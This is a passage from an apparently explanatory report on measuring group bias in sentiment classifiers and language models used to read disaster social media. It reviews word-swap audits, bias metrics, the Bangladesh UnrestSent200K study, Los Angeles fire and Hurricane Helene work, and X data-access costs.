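Averages this small would matter mainly to an office that ranked individual posts, though particular phrases had larger effects. IBM's service had a wider gap for transgender men and women, whose descriptions scored 0.09 lower than those that did not mention being transgender or cisgender. Companies update such services, so these figures are historical, and an office today would need to test the current version.

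The choice of supplier may change the result more than a word naming a social group does. Jung, Salminen and Jansen (2022), in *Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment*, compared four major commercial tools on social media posts and found that their results differed. An office that switched supplier between two floods could mistake this difference for a change in public mood. Scoring both sets of posts with the same version of one tool would avoid this.

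## The dispute over tests that swap one word, 2019 to 2025

Most audits of mention bias change one term in a sentence and compare the two scores. The case for this method is strong because only the changed term can have caused a gap. Among real posts, by contrast, those that mention women also differ from those that mention men in topic, length and mood, and any of these could explain a difference in accuracy. Swapping a word also saves work, because nobody has to label the sentences.

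From 2019 on, researchers disagreed about how to combine many such gaps into one number and how much they could conclude from gaps measured on a few invented sentences.

### Three formulas for the same scores

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, searched 146 papers for ways of measuring bias, found 26 suitable ones, and showed that 22 of them are versions of three formulas. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores of one sentence when it mentions each group in turn, and let s₀ be the score of a background sentence, such as the same sentence with no group word.

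- Pairwise: the average of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over every pair of groups.
- Background: the average of |sᵢ − s₀| over every group.
- Multi-group: one measure of the spread across all the groups, such as the highest score minus the lowest.

The researcher then averages the result over all the sentences in the test. Kiritchenko and Mohammad made a pairwise comparison of women with men. Prabhakaran and colleagues used a multi-group measure, the range for the names of celebrities.

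The table applies the three formulas to invented scores, from 0 to 1, for the sentence "There is a man waiting at number 12" and four versions of it that mention a disability.

| Program | a man | a deaf man | a blind man | an autistic man | a man in a wheelchair | Pairwise | Background | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
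| B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.10 |

For program A, three of the six pairs of disabilities differ by 0.12 and the other three do not differ, so the pairwise result is 0.36 ÷ 6 = 0.06. The pairwise formula ranks the programs B, A, C from fairest to least fair, the background formula ranks them A, C, B, and the range ranks them B, C, A.

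Program B does well on two formulas because it scores the four disabilities almost alike, but it lowers the score of every sentence that mentions any of them. An office that wants to know whether disabled residents get different scores from everyone else needs the background formula. To find out whether the program scores one particular disability differently, it needs the separate scores, because any average shrinks a gap that affects only one group.

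Two popular metrics add up the gaps without dividing by the number of groups. If each group's error rate differs from the overall rate by 0.02, such a metric gives 0.06 for the three age groups in Czarnowska and colleagues' test and 0.26 for the 13 disability groups, though the program is equally uneven on both. Ratios can also mislead, because a program that misreads four in 1,000 positive sentences about one group and one in 1,000 about another has four times the error rate for the first group but is nearly perfect for both.

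Absolute gaps also don't show the direction of the bias. Signed gaps do, but they can cancel out, as they did for the erratic programs that passed the gender test in 2018, so an office should look at both.

All six swap-based metrics listed by Czarnowska and colleagues use the program's probabilities, whereas many mood indices count labels. A fall in the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.80 does not change the label, but a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 can. The researchers recommend using at least one metric of each kind and choosing them according to the harm a mistake would cause. For example, if the worry is that a program reads good news about a group as bad, the relevant number is the share of positive sentences about that group that it misses.

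They tried the metrics on two sentiment classifiers, using 60 templates for each of seven attributes, and found the most bias for disability and the least for nationality. The nationality gaps were small, but on one classifier chance alone would produce such differences only about once in 70 trillion tries. A significance test can show that a gap is real, but an office also needs to know its size.

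### Rewording the templates

None of the formulas accounts for the choice of test sentences. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested whether that choice matters. They wrote 40 variants of the seven templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus that contain an emotion word, changing the tense or punctuation, using synonyms, or adding a few words. For example, "The conversation with [person] was [heartbreaking]" became "I had quite a [heartbreaking] chat with [person]". A small group of language specialists voted on which variants to keep.

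The researchers then trained one classifier on tweets from the 2018 competition and compared its scores for sentences about men and women for each template. The classifier scored sentences about men significantly more positively in six of the seven original templates. It showed no significant difference in the seventh, "I made [person] feel [angry]".

| Result for the original template | Variants | Men higher | Women higher | No significant difference |
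|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men higher (six templates) | 35 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| No significant difference (one template) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The verdict changed for 13 of the 40 variants. Nine lost the bias, one reversed it, and three showed a bias that the original did not. All 12 variants of two templates, including "The situation makes [person] feel [angry]", gave the same verdict as the original.

These results cast more doubt on conclusions drawn from a single template than on the overall result. Of the 40 variants, 28 favoured men and only one favoured women, so pooling them would probably lead a researcher to the same conclusion as before. A verdict can also change when a gap moves only slightly across the significance threshold, and Seshadri and colleagues do not report the size of the gaps for sentiment. Some variants changed more than the wording. "[Person] feels [angry]" became "[Person]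 is dealing with a [annoying] situation", which describes an event instead of a feeling and takes its emotion words from a different list.

Rewording the tests changed results more in other language tasks. One common test of general language models uses a single template, "[person] is [trait]", and checks whether the model associates the trait more with men or with women. With the original wording, the model associated 21% of negative traits more with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 71%, and "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. In toxicity detection, rewording raised one measure of the gaps between groups by 127% on average and lowered another by 25%.

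The sentiment experiment covers one model, trained on about 1,200 tweets. Seshadri and colleagues also cite studies in which retraining the same model from a different random start changed the gaps between groups. An audit of one trained copy may therefore not hold for the next version, even if the developer makes no deliberate changes.

### Which harm, and what is sentiment?

An earlier objection would remain even if the test sentences were better. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software, 15 of them about sentiment analysis, and examined what harm each paper was meant to address. They distinguish allocational harm, where a system shares out resources or opportunities unfairly, from representational harm, where it demeans a group, shows it in a worse light or fails to recognise it. Thirty papers gave allocational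 harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure it. About a third gave no ethical reason, and these often focused only on accuracy.

These differences are easy to miss because researchers have used "racial bias" for word vectors that place African American names near unpleasant words, sentiment programs that score those names differently, and toxicity programs that rate African American English as more offensive. The last is a form of author bias, and the other two concern mentions.

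The objection matters in practice for a disaster office. Sending a rescue boat late would be an allocational harm, and publishing a map that made one district look angrier than it was would be a representational one. Narrowing the score gap on a set of templates might reduce either harm, both or neither.

Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. They also ask them to draw on what linguists and sociologists know about language and power, to work with the people affected, and to consider whether some systems should exist at all. They list Blodgett's own 2016 work on dialect among the papers they criticise for measuring accuracy without discussing how Americans stigmatise Black speech.

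An audit that measures a gap is useful even if it doesn't settle what harm the gap does, because nobody can judge that harm until the gap is measured. Some audits did more than measure a gap. Blodgett and colleagues credit Kiritchenko and Mohammad with testing the stereotype of the angry Black woman, which social scientists had already studied.

The second missing definition is of sentiment itself. Venkit, Srinath and colleagues surveyed 189 papers for *The Sentiment Problem* (2023) and found that fewer than 5% tried to define it. Two of 60 papers that applied sentiment analysis, most often in medicine or government, defined the word. Two of 62 published models and datasets did, and the 62 used 11 different kinds of measurement.

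The meaning of "sentiment" has also changed. Early researchers classified opinions about shares and products, and in 2002 one group defined sentiment as the overall opinion towards the subject matter. By 2009, a team working on tweets had included personal feelings. Many of the classifiers that disaster researchers use build on this work, although people caught in a flood rarely write about it the way reviewers write about products.

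The definition determines which gaps count as bias. Venkit and colleagues ran five sentences through TextBlob, which scores text from −1 to +1.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| I am a beautiful person. | 0.85 |
| I am a tall person. | 0.00 |
| I am a mentally handicapped person. | −0.10 |
| I am a black person. | −0.16 |
| I am a blind person. | −0.50 |

If sentiment means the writer's opinion or feeling, the last three scores are plainly wrong, because the sentences express neither. If it means how pleasant most people would find the situation, someone might defend the score for blindness, though not the one for being Black. Requiring equal scores therefore means choosing a definition of sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's requirement is easy to defend because a first name doesn't describe a situation. Requiring equal scores is harder to defend for words about illness or injury, particularly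 in a disaster, where "my injured father" is worse news than "my father" and should probably score lower.

Venkit and colleagues propose ten questions for developers to answer in public, including how they define sentiment, who the intended users are, and which groups they tested for bias. Only 15 of the 43 models the researchers examined came with source code and only 16 with training data, so outsiders often cannot work out the answers themselves.

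### Sentences by people and by language models

Researchers who accept the criticism of templates have tried using real sentences, testing many wordings, and having a language model write the sentences. With each method, they lose some control over what differs between the two versions.

Several audits have swapped terms in real comments from Reddit and Facebook, which are longer and messier than templates and contain more slang. But Zhang and colleagues point out that natural text may already contain social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the program or the text. Sentences that paid contributors write on request have a similar problem. One sentence in CrowS-Pairs, the best-known set of this kind, links a stereotype about Asian drivers to the shape of their eyes. Replacing "Asians" with "White people" turns the sentence into nonsense, so a gap in the scores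 would be weak evidence of bias.

*BTC-SAM* (2025) hands the writing to a language model. The user types in only a kind of bias and the groups to compare, for example "gender: he, she", and the system continues in steps:

1. The language model lists topics and stereotypes linked to each group, such as "engineer" for "he" and "nurturer" for "she".
2. It writes sentences that combine a group and a stereotype and express some feeling.
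3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups. If the sentence comes back unchanged, it mentioned no group, and the system discards it.
4. It varies the sentences by replacing words, reversing the sentiment, changing the grammar, and adding new topics. Each new sentence goes through step 3 as well.

Reversing the sentiment was necessary because 78% to 93% of the first sentences were positive, and a test without complaints or fear would be of little use. The developers ran the system with ChatGPT-3.5 and a smaller open model for seven kinds of bias. The table compares the ChatGPT version with earlier test sets, including BiasTestGPT, in which ChatGPT writes sentences around terms a person supplies.

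| Test set | Sentences | Different words | Average words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 8,640 | 135 | 7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3,014 | 2,971 | 15 |
| BiasTestGPT | 17,304 | 4,077 | 18 |
| *BTC-SAM* | 23,562 | 5,693 | 22 |

The developers then ran the test sets on 14 freely available sentiment models. A model failed a test case if it gave two versions of a sentence different labels, or scores more than 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a demanding definition of bias, since the average gaps in the 2018 competition were at most 0.03. On race, the models failed 7.2% of the cases in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 11.2% of those in BTC-SAM and 12.9% of those in CrowS-Pairs. They also failed 17.0% of BTC-SAM's cases on religion and 20.5% of those on disability, two topics the Equity Evaluation Corpus doesn't cover.

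A higher failure rate doesn't make a test better, because flawed sentences and extra comparisons both raise the rate. A case fails if any two versions of a sentence get different results, so a sentence tested with five racial groups has ten pairs that could cause a failure, while a sentence tested with "he" and "she" has one.

The experiment supports Seshadri and colleagues on wording. For an average model, about 118 of the original sentences revealed a bias. Changing words, including reversing the sentiment, exposed about 51 biases that the original sentences had missed, and changing the grammar exposed about eight. For example, "He immersed himself in coding" and the same sentence about "she" got similar results, but the pair did not when reworded to begin "Immersed in coding." The counts for reworded sentences include only newly exposed biases, so they don't show how many disappeared.

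The developers say that the test sets largely agree on which models are more biased, but their results for individual models show weaker agreement. On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a model for financial tweets has a failure rate of 24.6% for gender, compared with 1.3% for a widely used model for general tweets. On BTC-SAM the order reverses, at 7.2% and 10.9%. Across all 14 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.4. The BTC-SAM row for gender may be mislabelled, because its average matches the summary figure for race. But the financial model also has a far higher failure rate than the general model on the corpus's race tests, and comparing the row with those results also gives a correlation of about 0.4.

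The generated sentences also contain errors that templates avoid. An automatic filter removed 1,279 cases, about 18%, and two of the researchers discarded another 635 by hand. The language model sometimes treated "straight" as meaning "strict" or as a direction. It invented a Muslim "Friday school" to match a Christian Sunday school, and it associated Ramadan with Sikhs.

The most serious errors are in pairs that differ in more than the one thing being tested. In one pair that several models failed, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones. "Vibrant" is a cheerful word, so the adjective alone could explain the difference in sentiment scores. A person reading the pairs can catch this, but then the test is no longer easy to run.

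### Three methods that rank five models differently

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared whole methods instead of sentences. They tested five general language models for gender and nationality bias, keeping the groups as similar as they could:

- Questions: the model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which tempt it to rely on a stereotype, and more correct answers count as less bias.
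- A judge: the model responds to about 350 loaded prompts, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and another language model rates each response from 0 (extremely biased) to 10.
- Sentiment: the model continues 300 sentence openings that mention different groups, and a BERT classifier scores the tone of each continuation. The final figure depends on the two groups whose scores differ most.

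On nationality, the smaller of two Llama models ranked last on the questions, second with the judge and third on sentiment. On gender, Google's Flan-T5 ranked first with the judge and last on sentiment.

Some of the disagreement came from the scoring rules. The judge gave a score of 7, which counted as unbiased, to Flan-T5's reply that men are obsessed with sports because "They are competitive". It gave a 5, which counted as biased, to a longer answer about historical, social, cultural and psychological factors. In one question, a British guest is rude to everyone at a party and the model must say who was rude. The Llama model said it could not answer, and the benchmark marked this as wrong, although a cautious answer is weak evidence of prejudice.

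Berrayana and colleagues conclude that the tests themselves may be biased, and they recommend comparing models by rank instead of trusting absolute scores. This advice is hard to follow because their own tests ranked the models differently. Weaknesses in the experiment could also have caused this disagreement without any bias in the methods. One of the five models tested was also the judge. The nationality test used about 300 openings for 31 groups, or roughly ten texts per nationality, and with samples this small, much of the largest gap among the 465 pairs is due to chance.

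The three methods also measure different things. A model can avoid stereotyped guesses and still write gloomier stories about Iranians than about Italians. In the sentiment method, the classifier may itself score some groups' names lower, and that difference could be mistaken for bias in the language model.

### What an office can say after a test

Suppose an emergency office tests its classifier by swapping "he" and "she" in 40 wordings, and the results match those of Seshadri and colleagues. The office can say that, on the day of the test, this version of the program gave men significantly more positive scores in 28 of the 40 wordings. It can also say that the swapped word caused the difference, and report the average gap under a named formula. If it runs the same sentences through another product, it can say which of the two had the smaller gaps on those sentences.

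To draw conclusions about posts in general, the office needs a representative sample. It could draw a random sample of 300 posts that mention a person, all from its last flood, and swap the name in each. If no label changes, it can be 95% confident that such a swap would change the label on fewer than about 1% of similar posts (3 ÷ 300). If 30 labels change, the estimated rate is 10%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. Forty templates cannot support such estimates, however many names the office puts into them, because the templates are not a random sample of real posts.

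The result would apply only to the names in the test and to floods where people write in much the same way. To find out whether anyone waited longer for a boat, the office would need a record of which posts its staff read and when.

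## Language models and crisis sentiment, 2024 to 2026

A prompted language model can score posts on the first day of a disaster, before anyone has labelled a post from it. Disaster researchers have used these models both to score posts directly and to produce cheap labels for training smaller models. Two 2026 projects tested how well this works, one on an uprising and floods in Bangladesh and the other on the Los Angeles fires and Hurricane Helene.

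### Two hundred thousand comments from Bangladesh

In the summer of 2024 a student-led uprising brought down the government of Bangladesh, and floods followed within weeks. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* introduces UnrestSent200K, a collection of 199,399 Bengali comments written on Facebook and YouTube between 5 July and 31 August, along with the posts they replied to.

Fourteen Bangladeshi undergraduates familiar with the events labelled the comments positive, neutral or negative. Two students labelled each comment. They agreed on 78.4% of the comments, and senior validators decided the rest. Two other validators later relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels and matched them 94.2% of the time. The work took about eight months, so nobody could have used these labels during the crisis.

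The labels mix the writer's mood with their attitude to the subject of the post. For example, someone commented "May Allah protect everyone" on a report that floods had killed 13 people, and the correct label is positive because the comment expresses solidarity. A mood index built on such labels could rise as people pray for the victims.

The researchers also removed comments with a lot of English in them or with Bengali written in Latin letters, so the results don't cover everyone who commented.

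### Reading the post above the comment

Many comments can be understood only alongside the post they answer. "Ah, what a matter of pride!" sounds like praise, but the post above it quoted the prime minister saying that a former servant now owned 4 billion taka. To measure how much the post helps, the researchers trained each of four BERT-style networks twice, once on comments alone and once on each comment joined to its post.

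| Network | Accuracy, comment only | Accuracy, post and comment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | 64.2% | 74.7% | 10.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 63.4% | 73.0% | 9.6 |
| mBERT | 61.1% | 69.9% | 8.8 |
| BanglaElectra | 62.0% | 69.0% | 7.0 |

Some gain was to be expected, since the people who labelled the comments had seen the posts. Some may also come from the test design. The researchers split the comments into training and test sets by phase and label, apparently without keeping comments on the same post together. Each post has about 100 comments, so most test comments probably had others from the same post in the training set. A network could learn that replies to a particular post are mostly angry and label other replies to it as angry regardless of their content. In a new disaster every post is new, so the gain might be smaller.

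A study that collects posts by keyword and scores replies without the posts they answer gives the classifier less information than a human reader would have.

### Seven weeks of drift

Classifiers lose accuracy as people write about new things in new ways, a problem called drift. To measure it, the researchers trained the four networks on comments from 5 July to 5 August and tested them on two later periods. BanglaBERT's F1 score fell from 0.72 on the ordinary test to 0.52 for 6 to 20 August and 0.51 for 21 to 31 August. The four networks lost 19 to 28 points on a scale of 100. Sosea and colleagues had found a loss of only about three points between the start of the pandemic and mid-2021.

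During the floods, BanglaBERT labelled 54.8% of the comments correctly. A program that labelled every comment negative would have been right about 56% of the time.

The loss may overstate the effect of time, for two reasons. The networks were trained on far fewer comments, 40,411 from the period up to 4 August compared with 139,581 in the ordinary training set. They were also tested on entirely new posts, which were mostly absent from the ordinary test. Training on an equally small random sample, with whole posts held back for testing, would show how much of the loss is due to time. The experiment also left out prompted models, which are not trained on the early comments and might lose less.

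The label counts for the five phases show why drift matters for a mood index. The last column gives the index, which compares positive and negative comments on a scale from −1 to +1 and leaves out neutral ones.

| Phase in 2024 | Comments | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early protests, 5–15 July | 6,727 | 48% | 18% | 33% | −0.18 |
| Crisis and internet blackout, 16 July–4 August | 33,684 | 39% | 20% | 41% | +0.03 |
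| After the blackout, 5–10 August | 46,197 | 44% | 23% | 33% | −0.14 |
| Political transition, 11–20 August | 69,536 | 49% | 22% | 30% | −0.24 |
| Floods, 21–31 August | 43,255 | 56% | 19% | 25% | −0.39 |

The researchers conclude that sentiment changed in abrupt steps, mainly when the blackout ended, based on an effect size that shows almost no difference between the blackout and the floods. Their own counts don't fit this, because the negative share rose in every phase after the blackout, from 39% to 56%. If the change was gradual, an office could keep up by labelling a new sample every week, but a sudden change would need a much quicker response.

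Sentiment on individual topics did change abruptly. Comments on job quota reform, for example, went from strongly positive just after the blackout to clearly negative in the next phase, while comments on flood relief stayed fairly steady in tone. Sentiment was most positive during the blackout, when many people in Bangladesh could not post, so participation bias may explain part of that peak.

### Small models and neutral comments

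Among the models that received only a prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did best, with 76.0% accuracy when given seven worked examples. Twelve small open models scored between 39% and 66%. Gemma-4B, a small Google model, had the best overall result, reaching 78.4% after further training on the labelled comments, up from 66.2% with examples in the prompt.

The two annotators also happened to agree with each other 78.4% of the time. The model still did worse than the average annotator, who matched the final label about 89% of the time, assuming the validators always picked one of the two disputed labels.

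The models tested were small or older. The largest open model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the commercial ones were smaller versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The 78.4% result applies to models of that size and does not show the limit for language models in late 2026.

BanglaBERT recognised 84% of negative comments and 63% of positive ones, but only 43% of neutral ones. It labelled 41% of the neutral comments negative, a mistake the prompted models also often made. BanglaBERT's average confidence when it was wrong was 0.977 out of 1, so an office could not remove these errors by discarding uncertain answers.

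These error rates would shift the index for 1,000 comments with the same mix of labels as the whole collection from its true value of −0.20 to between −0.25 and −0.40, depending on how many of the complete reversals were positive comments that the network classified as negative.

### Movement data and borrowed posts

Ma and colleagues worked on a different difficulty, which is that small towns send few posts. In February 2026 Ma and colleagues published a method for the Los Angeles fires that fills the gap with two other kinds of evidence, and in October Ma and colleagues extended it to Hurricane Helene, which struck Florida in September 2024. They used posts from 29 communities in California and 29 in Florida, where they had 40,880 posts. The method has five steps:

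1. The language model Mistral-8B labels a large number of posts, and a smaller program learns from those labels.
2. With each post, the smaller program also receives figures on how much people moved around in that city on that day, taken from anonymised phone data.
3. Two people label 2,000 posts for each disaster, and the program learns from these more reliable labels.
4. A second program works out which cities are alike, using 59 facts such as income, rent and age, together with the official risk of wildfire or hurricanes.
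5. For each city, the first program trains again on that city's own labelled posts and on posts borrowed from similar cities, which count for less.

The fourth step arranges cities mainly by how similar their hazard risks are. Two cities can therefore count as similar because both are exposed to wildfire, even if their residents write quite differently.

The fifth step can also rely on other places more than it seems to. Suppose a town has 10 labelled posts, and two similar cities have 100 and 200. The cities' weights add up to 1, say 0.6 and 0.4, but the program applies each city's weight to every one of its posts. The cities' posts therefore count as 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140, against 10 from the town. About 93% of the training weight for the "local" program at this stage comes from the two cities.

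### Scores for Los Angeles and Helene

The table gives the average F1 score over the three labels.

| Method | Los Angeles fires | Hurricane Helene |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa, a BERT-style network | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-8B | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Text only, same program for all cities | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Text only, adapted to each city | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Text and movement, same program for all cities | 0.55 | 0.75 |
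| Text and movement, adapted to each city | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The full method performed best in both disasters, but some of the methods it was compared with were weak. In California, the text-only program for all cities had an accuracy of 71.4% and an F1 score of 0.28. A program gets exactly these figures if it labels every post neutral and 71.4% of them are neutral. Movement data clearly improved a program that had learned nothing from the text, but this is weak evidence of how much it would improve a good text classifier.

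Florida is a better comparison because the text-only program worked there, and the full method's F1 score was only about three points higher. The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 500 posts in which the full method labelled 389 correctly and Mistral 375. Each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the 14-post lead could be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues chose Mistral after comparing eight language models. It labelled 75.4% of the posts correctly, compared with 65% for Gemini 2.5 and 60% and 55% for two versions of GPT-5. It would be surprising if much larger models did worse. The commercial models' scores are all multiples of 5%, which may mean they were tested on far fewer posts, and Mistral labelled only 67.9% correctly on the main California test. The comparison is too weak to show that small open models classify disaster posts better than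 large ones.

The two papers also give different sources for the movement data. Ma and colleagues named the company Spectus in February, but in October they named Veraset for both disasters. The California scores in the two papers are identical to four decimal places, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

### Does the method make the estimates fairer?

In February, Ma and colleagues wrote that their method significantly improves both accuracy and fairness, but the California scores for each label make this claim harder to accept.

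| Method | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Text and movement, same program for all cities | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Text and movement, adapted to each city | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The adapted program recognises gratitude and relief much better than Mistral does, but it is worse on negative posts, which include those about fear, loss and danger. These are the posts an emergency office would least want to misread. Borrowing posts from other cities, the step that should help small towns most, lowered the score for negative posts from 0.48 to 0.44. In Florida, however, the adapted program led on all three labels, though by only 0.01 on negative posts.

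The main evidence for fairness is a chart of the labels in the training data before and after the program borrowed posts. In Merced, a city in central California, the share of positive posts rose from zero to 34%. Ma and colleagues describe such changes as a narrower gap between urban and non-urban places. But the added posts came from other cities. The chart shows that the training data became more balanced, but not whether the program now reads posts from Merced more accurately.

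Neither paper compares accuracy in the 13 urban and 16 non-urban Californian communities, which would be a direct test. The California figures are consistent with a test set of 742 posts, of which 530 were neutral. The other 212, about seven per community, are too few to check accuracy in each community but enough for a rough comparison of the two groups.

In October Ma and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that borrowed posts cannot recover the views of residents who are not on the platform, and they dropped the word "fairness" from their abstract.

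The movement data could also add bias. Every post from one city on one day comes with the same movement figures, so the same sentence could count as positive in Pasadena and negative in neighbouring Altadena. That may sometimes be right, since "we're finally home" means more in a town that burned, but it is the same pattern as mention bias, with a city in place of a name. Researchers could measure it in the same way, by scoring a set of posts with their own city's movement figures, then with another city's, and comparing the results. Neither paper includes this test.

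Ma and colleagues also checked whether sentiment followed movement from day to day. In Altadena, movement explained 61% of the variation in the adapted program's scores and 55% of the variation in the text-only scores. The adapted program was almost certain to match movement more closely because it uses movement to choose its labels, and in October the researchers conceded that this is not independent validation. The relationship also changed direction between disasters. In California, people moved around more on days when posts were more positive, while in three of the four Florida cities they moved around less.

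### Why Los Angeles scored −1

The California maps use the same index as the Bangladesh table, calculated on all posts up to a given date. The index ignores neutral posts, which made up most of the California test set. A hypothetical city with 1,000 posts, none of them positive, would therefore score −1 whether 10 or 600 were negative, although the mood would be far worse in the second case.

The adapted program gave the city of Los Angeles a score of −1, while Mistral gave it −0.33. Ma and colleagues attribute the −1 to the two fire zones that met there and to evacuation orders that lasted until 27 January. Taken literally, though, the score means that the program found no positive posts in a huge city. It more likely missed some, given that its F1 score on positive posts was 0.47. The papers don't give the number of positive and negative posts for each city, so readers can't tell how much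 evidence is behind any of the scores.

Pasadena's score moved in the other direction, from −0.61 with Mistral to +0.25 with the adapted program. Among posts with any feeling in them, the share classified as positive went from about 20% to about 62%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the higher score reflects a strong emergency response and the work of volunteers. They proposed this after seeing the score, and they could have explained a low score just as easily by the deaths and destruction nearby.

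Labeling 400 of the Pasadena posts by hand would show which program is closer to a human reader. If 30% of them expressed some feeling, those 120 posts would give an index accurate to within about 0.18, and the two programs' indexes are 0.86 apart. Finding out how Pasadena residents felt would require a survey, and neither paper compares its scores with one.

### Getting posts after free access to X ended

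Most of the earlier disaster studies depended on free data from Twitter (now X). Ma and colleagues obtained their posts through Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring service, under an academic licence. The posts are not public, so other researchers can't easily rerun the analysis.

For *MASH*, Yao, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2026) collected 82,095 posts about Helene and Hurricane Milton from Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, which still let researchers download posts. They excluded X, explaining that it ended free academic access in 2023 and that its paid plans cost too much for a large collection. After they removed irrelevant posts, including some about the Miami Hurricanes football team, 59,607 remained.

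X has since changed its prices. According to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026), the company kept free access only for "for-good public utility apps" and moved other users of the free plan to paying for what they use. A public warning service might qualify for free access, but an ordinary research project probably would not. Pay-per-use also replaced two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). X limits pay-per-use customers to 2 million posts a month, and anyone who needs more has to negotiate a contract.

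A commercial guide, TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026*, gives an early 2026 price of $0.005 per post. The table applies that price and the monthly limit to three collections from earlier disaster research. The price may have changed since.

| Collection | Posts | Cost | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fires, before cleaning | 131,268 | $656 | 1 |
| Search for rescue requests during Harvey | 4.1 million | $20,500 | 3 |
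| Hurricane Sandy | 12.9 million | $64,500 | 7 |

A university could afford to study one regional fire, but a data collection on the scale of Hurricane Sandy would cost as much as a researcher's salary. An office that needed the larger collection within days would first have to negotiate a contract.

EU law may make it somewhat easier for European researchers to get data from X. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists X's ban on the independent collection of public posts among the reasons. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X's procedures for giving researchers access were also full of obstacles, and the company had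 90 working days to fix them. The decision concerns research into risks within the EU, so it may not help researchers who study disasters elsewhere, such as a hurricane in Florida.

On a video platform, a classifier that reads only text would score the caption and miss what the video shows, such as a person crying in front of a wrecked house. About 80% of the posts that Yao and colleagues kept are TikTok videos, with an average of 21 words of text. They therefore had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash judge text, images and video together, though they asked it about topics, bias and accuracy, not sentiment.

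An office that compared Twitter posts from 2017 with TikTok captions from 2024 would also be unable to separate a change of mood from a change of platform. Some emotion scores have matched surveys in Britain and the United States, but those scores came from Twitter posts, so the match doesn't resolve this problem.

### Little evidence of official use

None of these projects documents an emergency agency acting on a sentiment score in 2025 or 2026. In October Ma and colleagues wrote that agencies increasingly use social media to follow events and inform the public, but lack the staff to check what they find. They don't name a sentiment tool in official use, but they suggest that a map of sentiment scores should show how many posts are behind each city's score and mark the scores that rely on borrowed posts. They have not yet tried these ideas with emergency staff.

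The closest thing to a working tool is the research prototype in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), which uses BERT models to label each post by type, sentiment, emotion and place. ChatGPT then writes separate reports for the press, police, medics and firefighters, who can also put questions to a chatbot. The team tested the system on tweets from disasters between 2016 and 2019, and experts in the field preferred its reports to those ChatGPT wrote from the raw posts. This shows that the reports read well, but not that they would help a crew arrive sooner. The test also doesn't show whether the sentiment labels contributed anything, since ChatGPT had the type and place of each post to draw on too.

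Researchers who build language model tools for emergency response mostly work on tasks other than sentiment classification. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong et al., 2025) surveys this work. For the response phase, it lists programs that find relevant posts, identify needs and rescue requests, extract locations, and write summaries and rescue plans, but none that classify sentiment.

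Official use may still be wider than this research suggests, because an agency could buy sentiment scores as part of a monitoring service without publishing anything about it, and researchers mostly write about tools they build themselves.

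## Group bias in language models that judge sentiment, and attempts at repair, 2019 to 2026

A prompted language model has learned associations with names, genders and religions from general text, and these may affect how it scores a disaster post. A direct test would change only a name or group word in real posts and compare the model's sentiment scores. Most recent studies test something slightly different, such as the emotion a model attributes to a woman, the name it picks for a sentence, or the tone of text it writes about a group.

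### Anger for men, sadness for women

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, gave five language models 7,586 short descriptions of events, such as a serious argument with a dear person. The descriptions came from an international survey that asked people to recall times when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The researchers told each model to answer in the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion the event would cause. They used three wordings of the role and kept 212,936 one-word answers.

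| Emotion named | In the role of a man | In the role of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

Both roles received the same events, so the role caused these gaps. The gaps had the same direction in all five models. Mistral-7B had the smallest gaps, while the largest Llama 2 model attributed anger to men 3,270 times and to women 645 times.

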